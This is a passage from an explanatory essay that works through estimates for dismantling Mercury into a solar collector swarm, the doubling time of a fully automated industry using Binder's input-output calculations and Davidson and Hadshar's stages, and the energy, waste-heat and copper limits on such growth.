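One square kilometre is therefore enough to build about 670 more in a single cycle. The full swarm is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the size of the first array. Multiplying by 670 six times gives 9 × 10¹⁶, so the swarm is complete within six cycles. Six five-year cycles take 30 years, close to the published answer.

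This count is slightly too simple, because it treats everything lifted during a cycle as ready at the end of it. The last rock would then become collectors almost at once. On that basis Mercury would be gone after about 27 years, partway through the sixth cycle. A stricter version makes every kilogram wait the full five years. If *A*(*t*) is the working collector area after *t* years, it grows at the rate

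*A*′(*t*) = 135 × *A*(*t* − 5),

since each square kilometre lifts enough rock in a year for 135 more, which start work five years later. Starting from one square kilometre, the last rock leaves Mercury after about 36 years, and the last collectors are ready after 41.

The published figure lies between those of the two versions. Armstrong and Sandberg list their assumptions but not their equations, so it isn't clear why the figures differ. The difference hardly matters, because Armstrong and Sandberg also find that most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years. In the strict version, the share is 98%.

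### What the answer depends on

There is a five-year delay between digging up material and using it to collect energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mistakenly calls this delay "essentially the doubling time". Once the strict version is under way, the number of collectors in the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months, because each one supplies the energy to build so many others.

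Changing one input at a time in the strict version gives these results:

| Change | Years until the last rock leaves |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Starting array of 1,000 km² | 29 |
| 1% of the energy for lifting, not 10% | 59 |
| Ten years from rock to collector | 63 |
| One year from rock to collector | 10 |

Starting with an array a thousand times larger saves only seven years, or about one cycle in the simple count, so whoever pays for the project has little reason to send a large one. But doubling the processing time lengthens the job by three-quarters.

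Five years is a cautious estimate for making a sheet of metal and moving it into orbit, but it has to cover more than the collectors. Kurzgesagt, a science video channel, allows one month in the notes to its own version of the plan and concludes that the swarm could be complete within a decade.

### The machines that do the work

The mines, launchers and refineries must grow as fast as the power supply, yet Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation sets aside no material for them. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* objects that the calculation leaves out both refining and building infrastructure. The objection is right about infrastructure, but the nine-tenths share of the energy in the calculation covers refining.

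The omission is larger than it looks. A square kilometre of collector weighs about 3,900 tons and supplies enough energy to launch its own weight in rock every day and a half. If the equipment could also handle its own weight that fast, it would weigh as much as the collectors and add only about four years to the job. Shubov's steel-pipe machine is almost that fast, but his whole chain of machines would take two to three weeks, and NASA's lunar factory would take a year.

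If the equipment on Mercury and in orbit handles its own weight once a month, every ton of collector needs 22 tons of equipment, and the swarm grows 29-fold per cycle instead of 670-fold. The last rock would leave Mercury after about 70 years, or about 170 years with equipment as slow as NASA's factory. Neither delay matters to an argument about galaxies, but the speed of the machinery now affects the answer more than any of the five assumptions does.

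Surface area is another limit. If nearly all of Mercury leaves within four years, each square metre of its surface has to send up about 35 kilograms of rock every second, and the ground sinks by more than 500 metres a day. The launchers, diggers and power receivers would all have to move down with the surface and fit on it as it shrinks, even though their number can keep doubling.

### Waste heat

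Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The average per kilogram is less than the roughly nine megajoules needed to lift a kilogram from the intact planet's surface, because lifting gets easier as the planet shrinks. If a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, the project needs 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, or about 13 hours of the Sun's output. There is plenty of energy, but most of the other nine-tenths ends up as heat.

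Mercury has almost no air, so it can lose heat to space only by radiation. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates at most

*P* = σ*AT*⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴, and *T* is in kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. If all the waste heat of the last four years stayed on Mercury, each square metre would have to radiate about 1.7 billion watts. Its temperature would have to be about 13,000 K, more than twice that of the Sun's surface. Iron boils at about 3,100 K, so the machinery would have turned to vapour long before.

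Mirrors could not deliver so much power, since focused sunlight cannot heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors avoid this limit by converting sunlight into another form of energy, such as a microwave beam, and leaving the waste heat from that step in space. Physics allows this delivery, but not the cooling needed at the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core and suggest that its heat might help to power the project, but they set no limit on how fast the planet can shed the heat that the project itself produces.

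*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post critiquing the plan, calculates that Mercury's surface would reach 97,000 K if all the Sun's power went to the planet and became heat. This exaggerates the problem, because in the strict version less than 1% of the swarm is working when the last rock leaves. The post also finds that if the surface must stay cool enough for machinery, and half the energy goes into lifting, the project reaches its heat limit after about two decades and takes decades to millennia longer than the published 31 years.

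The same method gives the shortest time that cooling allows at other temperatures and efficiencies. Efficiency here means the share of the energy used on Mercury that goes into lifting:

| Surface temperature | 10% efficiency | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years | 140 years |
| 2,000 K | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years | 9 years |
| 4,000 K | 470 years | 53 years | 6 years | Under 1 year |

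These times are too short, because they assume Mercury stays at its full size. As the planet shrinks, it has less surface to cool from, which adds about two-thirds to the time. At 1,000 K and 10% efficiency, the job would then take about 200,000 years. The bottom row is not achievable, since 4,000 K is roughly the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known, and the rock and iron under the machines would melt at around 2,000 K. Even temperatures near 1,000 K (730 °C) would be hard on motors and electronics.

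### Ways to lose the heat

The obvious remedy is to move the refineries into orbit, where Armstrong and Sandberg already place a factory. Only receiving power, digging and launching would then heat the planet. They cite designs for superconducting coilguns that could in theory launch their probes with close to 100% efficiency, but they assume only 50% in practice. At 50%, lifting all of Mercury would still take 13,000 years at 1,000 K. To finish in four years at that temperature, the machines on the surface could waste only about 0.03% of their energy.

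Armstrong and Sandberg say that Robert Bradbury's unpublished analysis inspired their scheme. Bradbury had defended it on a mailing list in July 1999, long before their paper. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quoted his claim that machines could take Mercury apart in about 11 days, with collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre, and objected that the surface was already hot for machinery. Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, answered that the 11 days required nanotechnology, and that the heating depended on how efficiently the machines used the power. He granted that the power might at some point exceed what any cooling technology could handle. Leitl called this "a very stringent constraint indeed". He was right, at least about the 11 days, because at that pace even waste heat equal to 1% of the lifting energy would require a surface at about 8,000 K.

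Bradbury's next reply, in *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999), was to put the heat into the planet, the departing rock and radiators. He thought receivers tuned to a single colour of laser light could convert 70 to 90% of that light into electricity. Even with a perfect launcher, a 90% receiver would leave the surface no better off than in the 90% column above, so his proposal depends mainly on the three places he would put the heat.

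Rock absorbs about half a megajoule per kilogram when it warms by 1,000 degrees. At 10% efficiency, the project produces about 49 megajoules of waste heat for each kilogram it lifts, so warming the rock would absorb only 1% of it. At 90% efficiency, the waste falls to 0.6 megajoules per kilogram, and rock that left hot could carry most of it away. This could work well in the outer layers, but most of Mercury's mass is in its iron core, which is already hot and could absorb little more. Leaving the heat in the ground is less promising, because it spreads only about 25 metres through rock in ten years.

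Bradbury's radiators would stand on tall stalks of diamond-like material, with fluid carrying heat up from the surface. To dismantle Mercury in four years, radiators at 1,000 K would need a total area 30,000 times the planet's surface at 10% efficiency, or about 370 times at 90%. The second figure is not absurd compared with a swarm that would have more than 500 million times Mercury's area. But the radiators would have to stay intact while the planet beneath them was taken apart, and nobody has published a design.

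*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests that machines could toss rock a few hundred metres above the airless surface, where a heavy satellite would scoop it up as it passed. The collision would waste about half the energy as heat, but the satellite would carry that heat away. The post doesn't establish whether the scoop would survive.

Smaller bodies are much easier to cool, as Leitl also pointed out. The energy needed to take a body apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, while its surface area rises only with the square. A body with a tenth of Mercury's radius has a thousandth of its mass, but at the same temperature and efficiency it could shed the heat from lifting its material in a thousandth of the time. A thousand such bodies, mined at the same time, would supply as much material as Mercury a thousand times faster. Refining would still produce heat in proportion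 to the mass, though factories spread through space could radiate it.

The asteroid belt does not contain a thousand such bodies. Its mass is less than a hundredth of Mercury's, and sunlight there is much weaker, which slows the early cycles. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* still prefers asteroids and expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. That range comes from an unpublished model, and the paper describes it as a subjective opinion.

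Asteroids could be enough if the collectors were lighter. The film that Armstrong and Sandberg have in mind is about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Made of iron, it would weigh 8 grams per square metre without its struts, about a five-hundredth of the weight in their calculation. If complete collectors weighed 39 grams per square metre, a hundredth of the weight in the calculation, the swarm would need only 1% of Mercury. Lifting the outermost 1% takes 1.7% of the energy needed to lift the whole planet, so at 1,000 K the heat limit would fall from 13,000 years to about 220 at 50% efficiency, and from 1,500 to about 25 at 90%. Making the collectors thinner therefore lowers the limit more than any cooling scheme does.

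### How much of the swarm the argument needs

Waste heat rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years at the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume. A large enough project needs a way to shed its waste heat, in addition to their conditions of time, equipment and energy. Doubling the number of machines doesn't help once the planet's surface is radiating as much heat as it can.

But growth reaches this limit late. With the surface at 1,000 K and only 10% efficiency, the strict version grows unchecked for about 23 years. By then, the working collectors cover 1.6 billion square kilometres, about three times the Earth's surface. If the equipment handles its own weight once a month, reaching the same point takes about 46 years. The feedback loop, starting from one square kilometre, still does nearly everything that Armstrong and Sandberg claim for it.

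After that, Mercury can launch rock only at a steady rate, enough for some 210 billion square kilometres of new collectors a year. A century at this rate would produce about a two-thousandth of the full swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest launch of 30-gram replicators to every reachable galaxy needs six hours of the full swarm's output, which the partial swarm could supply in about 500 days.

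The conclusion is less secure for heavy probes. With the 500-ton replicator, the same kind of launch would take 11,400 years even with the complete swarm. A swarm one two-thousandth the size would take about 23 million years.

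## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

Two recent estimates suggest that a fully automated industry could double in about a year with today's production methods. Physical output now takes a few decades to double. Both estimates use data on real factories and wages, so they have a firmer basis than the one-year replication time that NASA's team chose for its lunar factory. But neither has been peer reviewed, and both assume full automation.

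### Why labour limits growth today

An excavation company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh excavator. It can buy bigger ones, but each increase in size helps less than the last. Likewise, industry as a whole could build machines and factories much faster than it does, but it would have no workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

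This limit disappears if industry can manufacture its workers. A new factory that needs a hundred workers can order a hundred robots from another factory. Economists usually expect a rich country to need new technology to keep growing, because a fixed workforce gains less and less from extra machines. If the workforce grows along with the machines, those gains need not shrink. The pace of growth then depends on how long industry takes to produce as much equipment as it already has.

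### An economy with two industries

To calculate the doubling time, economists need to know what each industry uses. An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann worked out the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy described by such a table can grow when it reinvests all its output.

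Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, labour is free, and machines never wear out. Each machine in the steelworks makes 20 tons of steel a year. Each machine in the machine works builds one new machine a year from 10 tons of steel. The economy starts with 30 machines:

| Industry | Machines in use | Output per year | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 10 | 200 tons of steel | Into 20 new machines |
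| Machine works | 20 | 20 machines | A third to the steelworks, two-thirds to the machine works |

A stock of 30 machines that adds 20 a year grows at a rate of 20/30, or about 0.67 a year. New machines start work at once, so growth compounds and the stock doubles in 0.693/0.67 years, or just over a year.

The growth rate depends on how the machines are divided between the industries. With 15 machines in each industry, the steelworks would make 300 tons but the machine works could use only 150, and the growth rate would start at 0.5. With 5 machines in the steelworks and 25 in the machine works, the steelworks would make enough steel for only 10 new machines, and the rate would start at 0.33. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate for the best mix, which here has a third of the machines in the steelworks.

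Wear and labour both lower the rate. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 3 of the 20 new ones are replacements, and the rate falls from 0.67 to 0.57. If instead every machine needs a robot to run it, and a robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does, the economy can make about 18 machines a year with their robots, and the rate is 0.61. Robots slow growth only a little if they take much less steel and machine time to build than the equipment they run.

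For hundreds of industries the calculation has the same form:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* is the list of every industry's output. *Ax* is the material the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. A computer solves the equation for *g* and the mix of industries. Only one solution has a positive output from every industry, and its *g* is the von Neumann growth rate.

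### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder applied this method to American industry in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined official 2017 tables covering 398 industries with data on each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast these wear out, and the public roads, water systems and power plants that industry relies on. The buildings, equipment and public infrastructure total about $34 trillion.

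To replace human labour, he added two industries, one that makes robots and one that provides computing. His central case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of four people, because it works around the clock. A data-centre server with eight AI chips provides enough computing for the mental work of 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be a hundred times too high or too low.

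The growth rates per year depend on how intensively factories use their equipment:

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week without a stop | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

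Binder expects an automated industry to fall between the last two rows. His main figure is 0.79, which means doubling in about ten and a half months.

In an economy growing this fast, construction rises from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Shops, restaurants and most other consumer services drop out because they contribute nothing to making machines.

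As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data gave misleading results, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54, so its result does not depend on an unusual mix of industries. This check could not reveal an error in the method, because such an error would affect every country.

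One possible source of error is that the tables record purchases, not tasks. They show how much steel and electricity a car plant buys, but not what its workers do when a part jams or a delivery is late. Binder assumes robots and software do all this work as well as the people they replace. If they did it badly, the plant would need more equipment for the same output, and growth would be slower.

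Binder published the series as online posts. He wrote the appendices with heavy help from an AI model and describes them as less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he lowered the growth rates moderately after making his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic.

### The cost of waiting for factories

The rates in the table assume that new equipment starts work as soon as it is made, but steel and concrete sit in a half-built factory for months without producing anything. We can estimate the effect of this construction lag with a single-industry model that Binder uses.

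Suppose that the industry's equipment, *K*, produces new equipment at the rate *a*, but that the new equipment becomes useful only after a lag of τ years. The working stock then grows according to

*K*′(*t*) = *a* × *K*(*t* − τ).

If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*g*τ) when the lag began. So

*g* = *a* × exp(−*g*τ).

The growth rate appears on both sides because a delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. The equation is easy to solve by trial and error. With *a* = 0.8 and a lag of two years, a guess of *g* = 0.8 makes the right-hand side 0.16, so the guess is much too high. A guess of 0.38 makes it 0.37, which is close. The two-year lag therefore cuts growth by more than half, from 0.8 to about 0.38.

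The same equation gives the doubling time for other lags, and for equipment that is twice as productive:

| Construction lag | Growth rate if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if *a* = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
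| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

Doubling the productivity of equipment halves the doubling time if there is no construction lag, but shortens it by only a quarter if factories take five years to build. The Mercury swarm follows the same equation, but it grows quickly despite its five-year lag because each collector powers the construction of many more.

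The lag is shorter than the full building time, because a builder does not use all the materials on the first day. Binder assumes it is about half the building time. Citing Tesla's Shanghai plant, he assumes that the best builders now need about six months for a large factory, which gives a lag of about three months. But the Shanghai plant took about ten months, so its lag was closer to five.

The difference has little effect on his result. In the full model, with a lag of about five weeks for equipment, increasing the lag for buildings from three months to six lowers the growth rate only from 0.70 to 0.66. Industry would then double in 12 to 13 months. He later gave 0.63 for the same lags, and 0.68 for a version in which each industry has its own lags. Even a two-year lag for buildings leaves a rate of 0.48. The lag for buildings matters less than in the one-industry model because buildings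 are only about half of the capital, and the equipment inside them arrives much sooner.

Binder's summary figure, 0.59, also allows for costlier mining and energy. It implies a doubling time of 14 months.

### How much output goes into growth

All these rates assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. According to Binder, an automated economy would double every 20 months if its owners reinvested half its output. The other half would go to people as goods and services, and would also double every 20 months. If the economy reinvested only a fifth, its growth rate would be about 0.16 a year before accounting for lags, which still means doubling in a little over four years.

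Economists often model this choice with an imaginary planner who weighs consumption today against consumption later. The planner's decision depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Published estimates range from about 1, where the planner reinvests nearly everything, to about 2, where the planner reinvests about half. With one set of assumptions in this range, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 2.2 years, after accounting for lags and higher resource costs.

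No such planner exists, and Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all its output. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour could hardly ignore this, but the same fear could lead it to spend its output on weapons instead of reinvesting it.

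### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy doesn't yet have the fast-growing mix of industries. It has many shops and offices and too few plants that make machine tools. Like the two-industry economy with half its machines in the wrong place, it would have to correct this imbalance before it could grow at full speed.

In a simple model, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Binder finds that the sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years if it received 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing. With 0.1%, it would take about twelve years, only about seven years longer, because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

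Binder then modelled the change across 71 separate industries, never letting consumption fall below today's level. In his model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. He estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

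Construction lags account for much of the time the first doubling takes. If plants ran day and night and new capacity started work at once, electricity and other utilities would double in 2.4 years. With an average lag of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Tearing down offices and houses for their materials would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and much of what they contain wouldn't help build a factory.

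The number of robots would pass 20 million after about four years, which roughly matches Denain and Rivière's estimate of how many humanoids manufacturers could make if demand soared.

Most people might not experience abundance in the first years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Factories might even hire more people during the boom. His model also assumes that everyone foresees what is coming, so investment shifts to the right industries from the first day. Real investors would take time to be convinced, which would delay the first doubling. But companies might already have built many robots and power plants before full automation arrived, which could speed it up.

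### Changing the production methods

Factories designed for human workers are a poor fit for robots, so Binder thinks an automated economy would grow considerably faster than his main estimate. In a later part of the series, he puts the growth rate between 1 and 2 a year with existing or older production methods, which means doubling every four to eight months. He combines several changes:

- Companies stop building offices, canteens and drivers' cabs, and stop buying services such as payroll.
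- Every plant gets closer to the productivity of the best plants in its industry.
- Engineers build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so most of that life is worth very little.
- Industries return to methods that use more labour and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers may be a better choice than a modern one with five, if the workers are cheap robots and the old mill needs much less equipment.

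The last change goes against a long trend. Between 1947 and 2017, the free-labour growth rate of the American economy fell by more than half, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of capital needed to produce a given output.

Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers. Combined with faster construction, this brings the rate to 0.88. The other changes are more speculative. An AI model supplied the figures for how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support them. He could match only 97 of the 398 industries with older versions of themselves. The fastest results also assume that permits take no time and that every project matches the quickest construction anyone has achieved. The four-to-eight-month estimate is therefore much less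 certain than the one-year estimate.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure for the first doublings but expect growth to accelerate. They describe three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology (building with machines on the scale of atoms). A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

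During the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems watch through cameras and tell them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by about ten. They estimate a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run companies, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

That seems too high. Good companies do well partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. American labour statistics also suggest a smaller gap between companies. A plant that just makes the top tenth gets only about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. And existing equipment limits what extra workers can produce, since a furnace melts only so much steel in an hour.

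The stage of autonomous factories begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

| Method | Starting figures | First result | Result after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the value of a factory's yearly output with the value of its equipment | US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital | About 2 years | About 1 year or less |
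| Compare what a robot earns with what it costs | A robot does $240,000 of work a year and costs $100,000 | About 5 months | About 1 year or less |

When comparing output with equipment, they adjust mainly for AI management, which they think could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. When comparing earnings with cost, they lengthen the doubling time because a growing robot industry would have to build new factories quickly, then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

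These adjustments are rough. The paper's main text and summary of methods give about a year, but the end of its appendix suggests "a few years". The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with equipment.

### From years to days

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience, and halving the cost of making a robot doubles the growth rate. They estimate from data on other industries that the number of robots will double between one and five times before that cost halves.

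Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 years and so on, which never reaches six years however many doublings there are. No real industry can double infinitely often in six years, so something must stop the acceleration. The question is how short the doubling time could become before that happens.

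Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines that reproduce, based on how fast animal populations grow. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and an egg becomes an adult in about a week, so a population in ideal conditions can double in days. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar use these animals for comparison because both have brains and can respond to their surroundings.

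The comparison shows that complex things can physically multiply this quickly. But a fly in a laboratory eats food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's constructor takes finished parts from its sea of spares. A robot industry has to make its parts from ore and also build chips, furnaces and power plants. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fruit flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy. They also point out that growth could stall if factories or other equipment did not get cheaper as quickly as robots.

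Construction lag is another reason for doubt. Suppose robots and factories start with a doubling time of one year, then become 64 times easier to make. Without any lag, they would double every six days. With a lag of only three months, the equation above gives a doubling time of five weeks. For them to double in days, engineers would have to shorten the lag to days too, which is probably why Davidson and Hadshar place the fastest growth in the nanotechnology stage, where the machines are tiny.

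### Chip plants and expensive robots

Some readers of Binder's series think chips would hold back growth. Every robot needs them, and the most advanced chip plants take years to build and depend on Dutch lithography machines.

Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to matter much. The whole electronics industry is only about 6% of output in his fast-growing economy, so the economy could build chip plants well ahead of need. If a plant takes three years to build and its materials wait half that time on average, an economy growing at 0.66 a year has to commit about 2.7 times as much to chip plants as it would if they were ready at once. The whole economy could bear that increase, though it would be large for a single industry.

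This answers the objection for an economy that is already growing steadily, but it is less convincing for the first few years. A shortage of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product, and extra money can't produce a lithography machine before its maker has the capacity to build it. Binder suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older types of chip much more easily, but admitted that he had not studied the problem in detail and that his tables might not show it because they group it within a larger industry.

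AI chip production doubles roughly every year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. This gives the optimists some support, but AI chip production can grow partly by taking over capacity that would otherwise make other chips, and the chip industry as a whole cannot grow that way. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how robots could eventually build and operate chip plants and mine the raw materials for chips, though this would help only once robots could do such work.

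Robots might also cost more than Binder assumes. In his own table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from about ten months to eighteen. Yet he writes in his essay for a general audience that such an increase would have no significant effect on growth.

The tenfold case is plausible for robots. It implies a price of $300,000, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mass production should bring this down, since a humanoid uses much the same materials as a car. But a robot that works at a fifth of human speed, as Physical Intelligence's robot did with its key, is in effect five times as expensive as one that works at human speed, and frequent breakdowns would raise the cost further. High costs would slow growth without preventing it, since even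 an economy that doubles every eighteen months grows a hundredfold in ten years.

### Who would buy the output

Companies today make things because someone ultimately wants to use them. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy kept doubling. Another pointed out that people who lost their wages to robots might not be able to buy much.

In the early years, most of the output would go to other producers rather than consumers. Steelworks would sell to machine makers, who would sell to builders of steelworks, and the investors who owned these companies would pay for the expansion. But investors put money into factories because they expect someone to want the products eventually. Without that expectation, they would stop building even if the machines could continue.

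Unmet demand could absorb the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. People without wages could buy this output only if they owned part of the industry or governments gave them an income, so demand depends on politics as well as needs.

Beyond that point, Binder relies mainly on rivalry to explain why growth would continue. In an interview for Forethought, he discussed why competition makes it hard for countries to settle for slow growth. An arms race has no natural point at which participants have enough, and a single group with an ambition such as settling space could also use a great deal of output. Still, governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, and a country that already dominated its rivals might see little reason to keep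 doubling its industry.

Input-output tables cannot show what people would choose. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) says Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has written very little about how likely it is. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

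## How much energy and raw material would it need?

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, and get most of it by burning coal, oil and gas. If an automated industry's energy use doubled whenever its output did, it would meet these limits:

| Limit | Power | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth as much as doubling its carbon dioxide would | 2,000 TW | 100 | 6.6 |
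| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 TW | 300 | 8.2 |
| All the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 120,000 TW | 6,000 | 12.6 |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output, used at 10% efficiency | 38 billion TW | 1.9 billion | 31 |
| The Sun's entire output | 380 trillion TW | 19 trillion | 44 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the figure for land, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the figure of a thousandth of the Sun's output. After 13 years of doubling every year, industry would need more power than Earth absorbs from sunlight. Any further growth would need solar collectors in space, such as Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm.

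Energy use might rise a little more slowly than output. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because motors waste much less energy than engines. Switching from fuel to electricity would therefore allow at most one and a half doublings of output without more energy, and an economy can make that switch only once.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over Earth's surface, 20 TW of heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the climate. A hundred times as much would be 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the planet by about 3 °C in the long run.

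A thousandfold increase in energy use, or ten doublings, would release 40 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. Earth would have to be about 10 °C hotter to radiate that extra heat into space, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. People and crops could not tolerate this, though machines might.

These figures apply to energy from fuel or nuclear reactions, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre on a patch of bright sand. The sand reflects about 35% of it and absorbs 130 watts. A panel that reflects only 10% absorbs 180 watts and delivers perhaps 40 of them as electricity, which turns into heat wherever someone uses it. The panel therefore adds 50 watts of heat for 40 watts of electricity,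 or 1.25 watts for each watt delivered. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts for each watt delivered.

Solar panels would add even less heat on dark surfaces. The sea already absorbs more than 90% of the sunlight that falls on it, so floating panels would add almost no heat. Power beamed down from orbit would all become extra heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet.

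### How much solar power Earth could supply

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought think energy would not limit an industrial explosion for a long time. They say people could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. To get this, they multiply 500 watts per square metre by 7.2 million square kilometres of ocean, which gives 3,600 TW.

That calculation treats all the sunlight as usable power, and 500 watts per square metre is too high for an average over day and night. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes 200 watts at a sunny site and 40 watts of delivered electricity. At 40 watts, MacAskill and Moorhouse's patch of ocean would supply about 290 TW, or 14 times present use. Supplying 100 times present use is still physically possible, but it would take 50 million square kilometres, which is 14% of the oceans or a third of the land. That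 is about the combined area of the world's deserts, including Antarctica. If one unit of electricity can replace three units of energy from fuel, the area could shrink to about 17 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russia.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also check whether there is enough copper. At 5.5 tons per megawatt, their solar plants would need 20 billion tons, but known reserves, other discovered deposits and estimated undiscovered ones total only 6.6 billion. The real gap is wider, because the 5.5 tons is per megawatt of peak capacity, and panels deliver about a sixth of their peak on average. Conventional solar plants that delivered an average of 2,000 TW would need about 70 billion tons.

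MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that miners could extract copper from ordinary rock. They estimate that the continental crust contains 132 trillion tons of copper and say that 15% of it would be enough. Both numbers are wrong, and both errors make their case look weaker than it is. The crustal mass they give in kilograms implies about 1,300 trillion tons of copper, and 20 billion tons is 0.015% of 132 trillion, not 15%. Even 70 billion tons is about 0.005% of the corrected total.

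But nobody mines ordinary rock for copper, because it would take far more energy than using ore. In ore, copper forms mineral grains that a mill can separate out. Average crust contains only 0.006% copper. Below about 0.1%, single copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of common minerals, so a refiner has to break down the whole rock chemically. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as processing ore. A conventional solar plant would then have to run for 4 to 40 years to generate the energy used to extract its copper.

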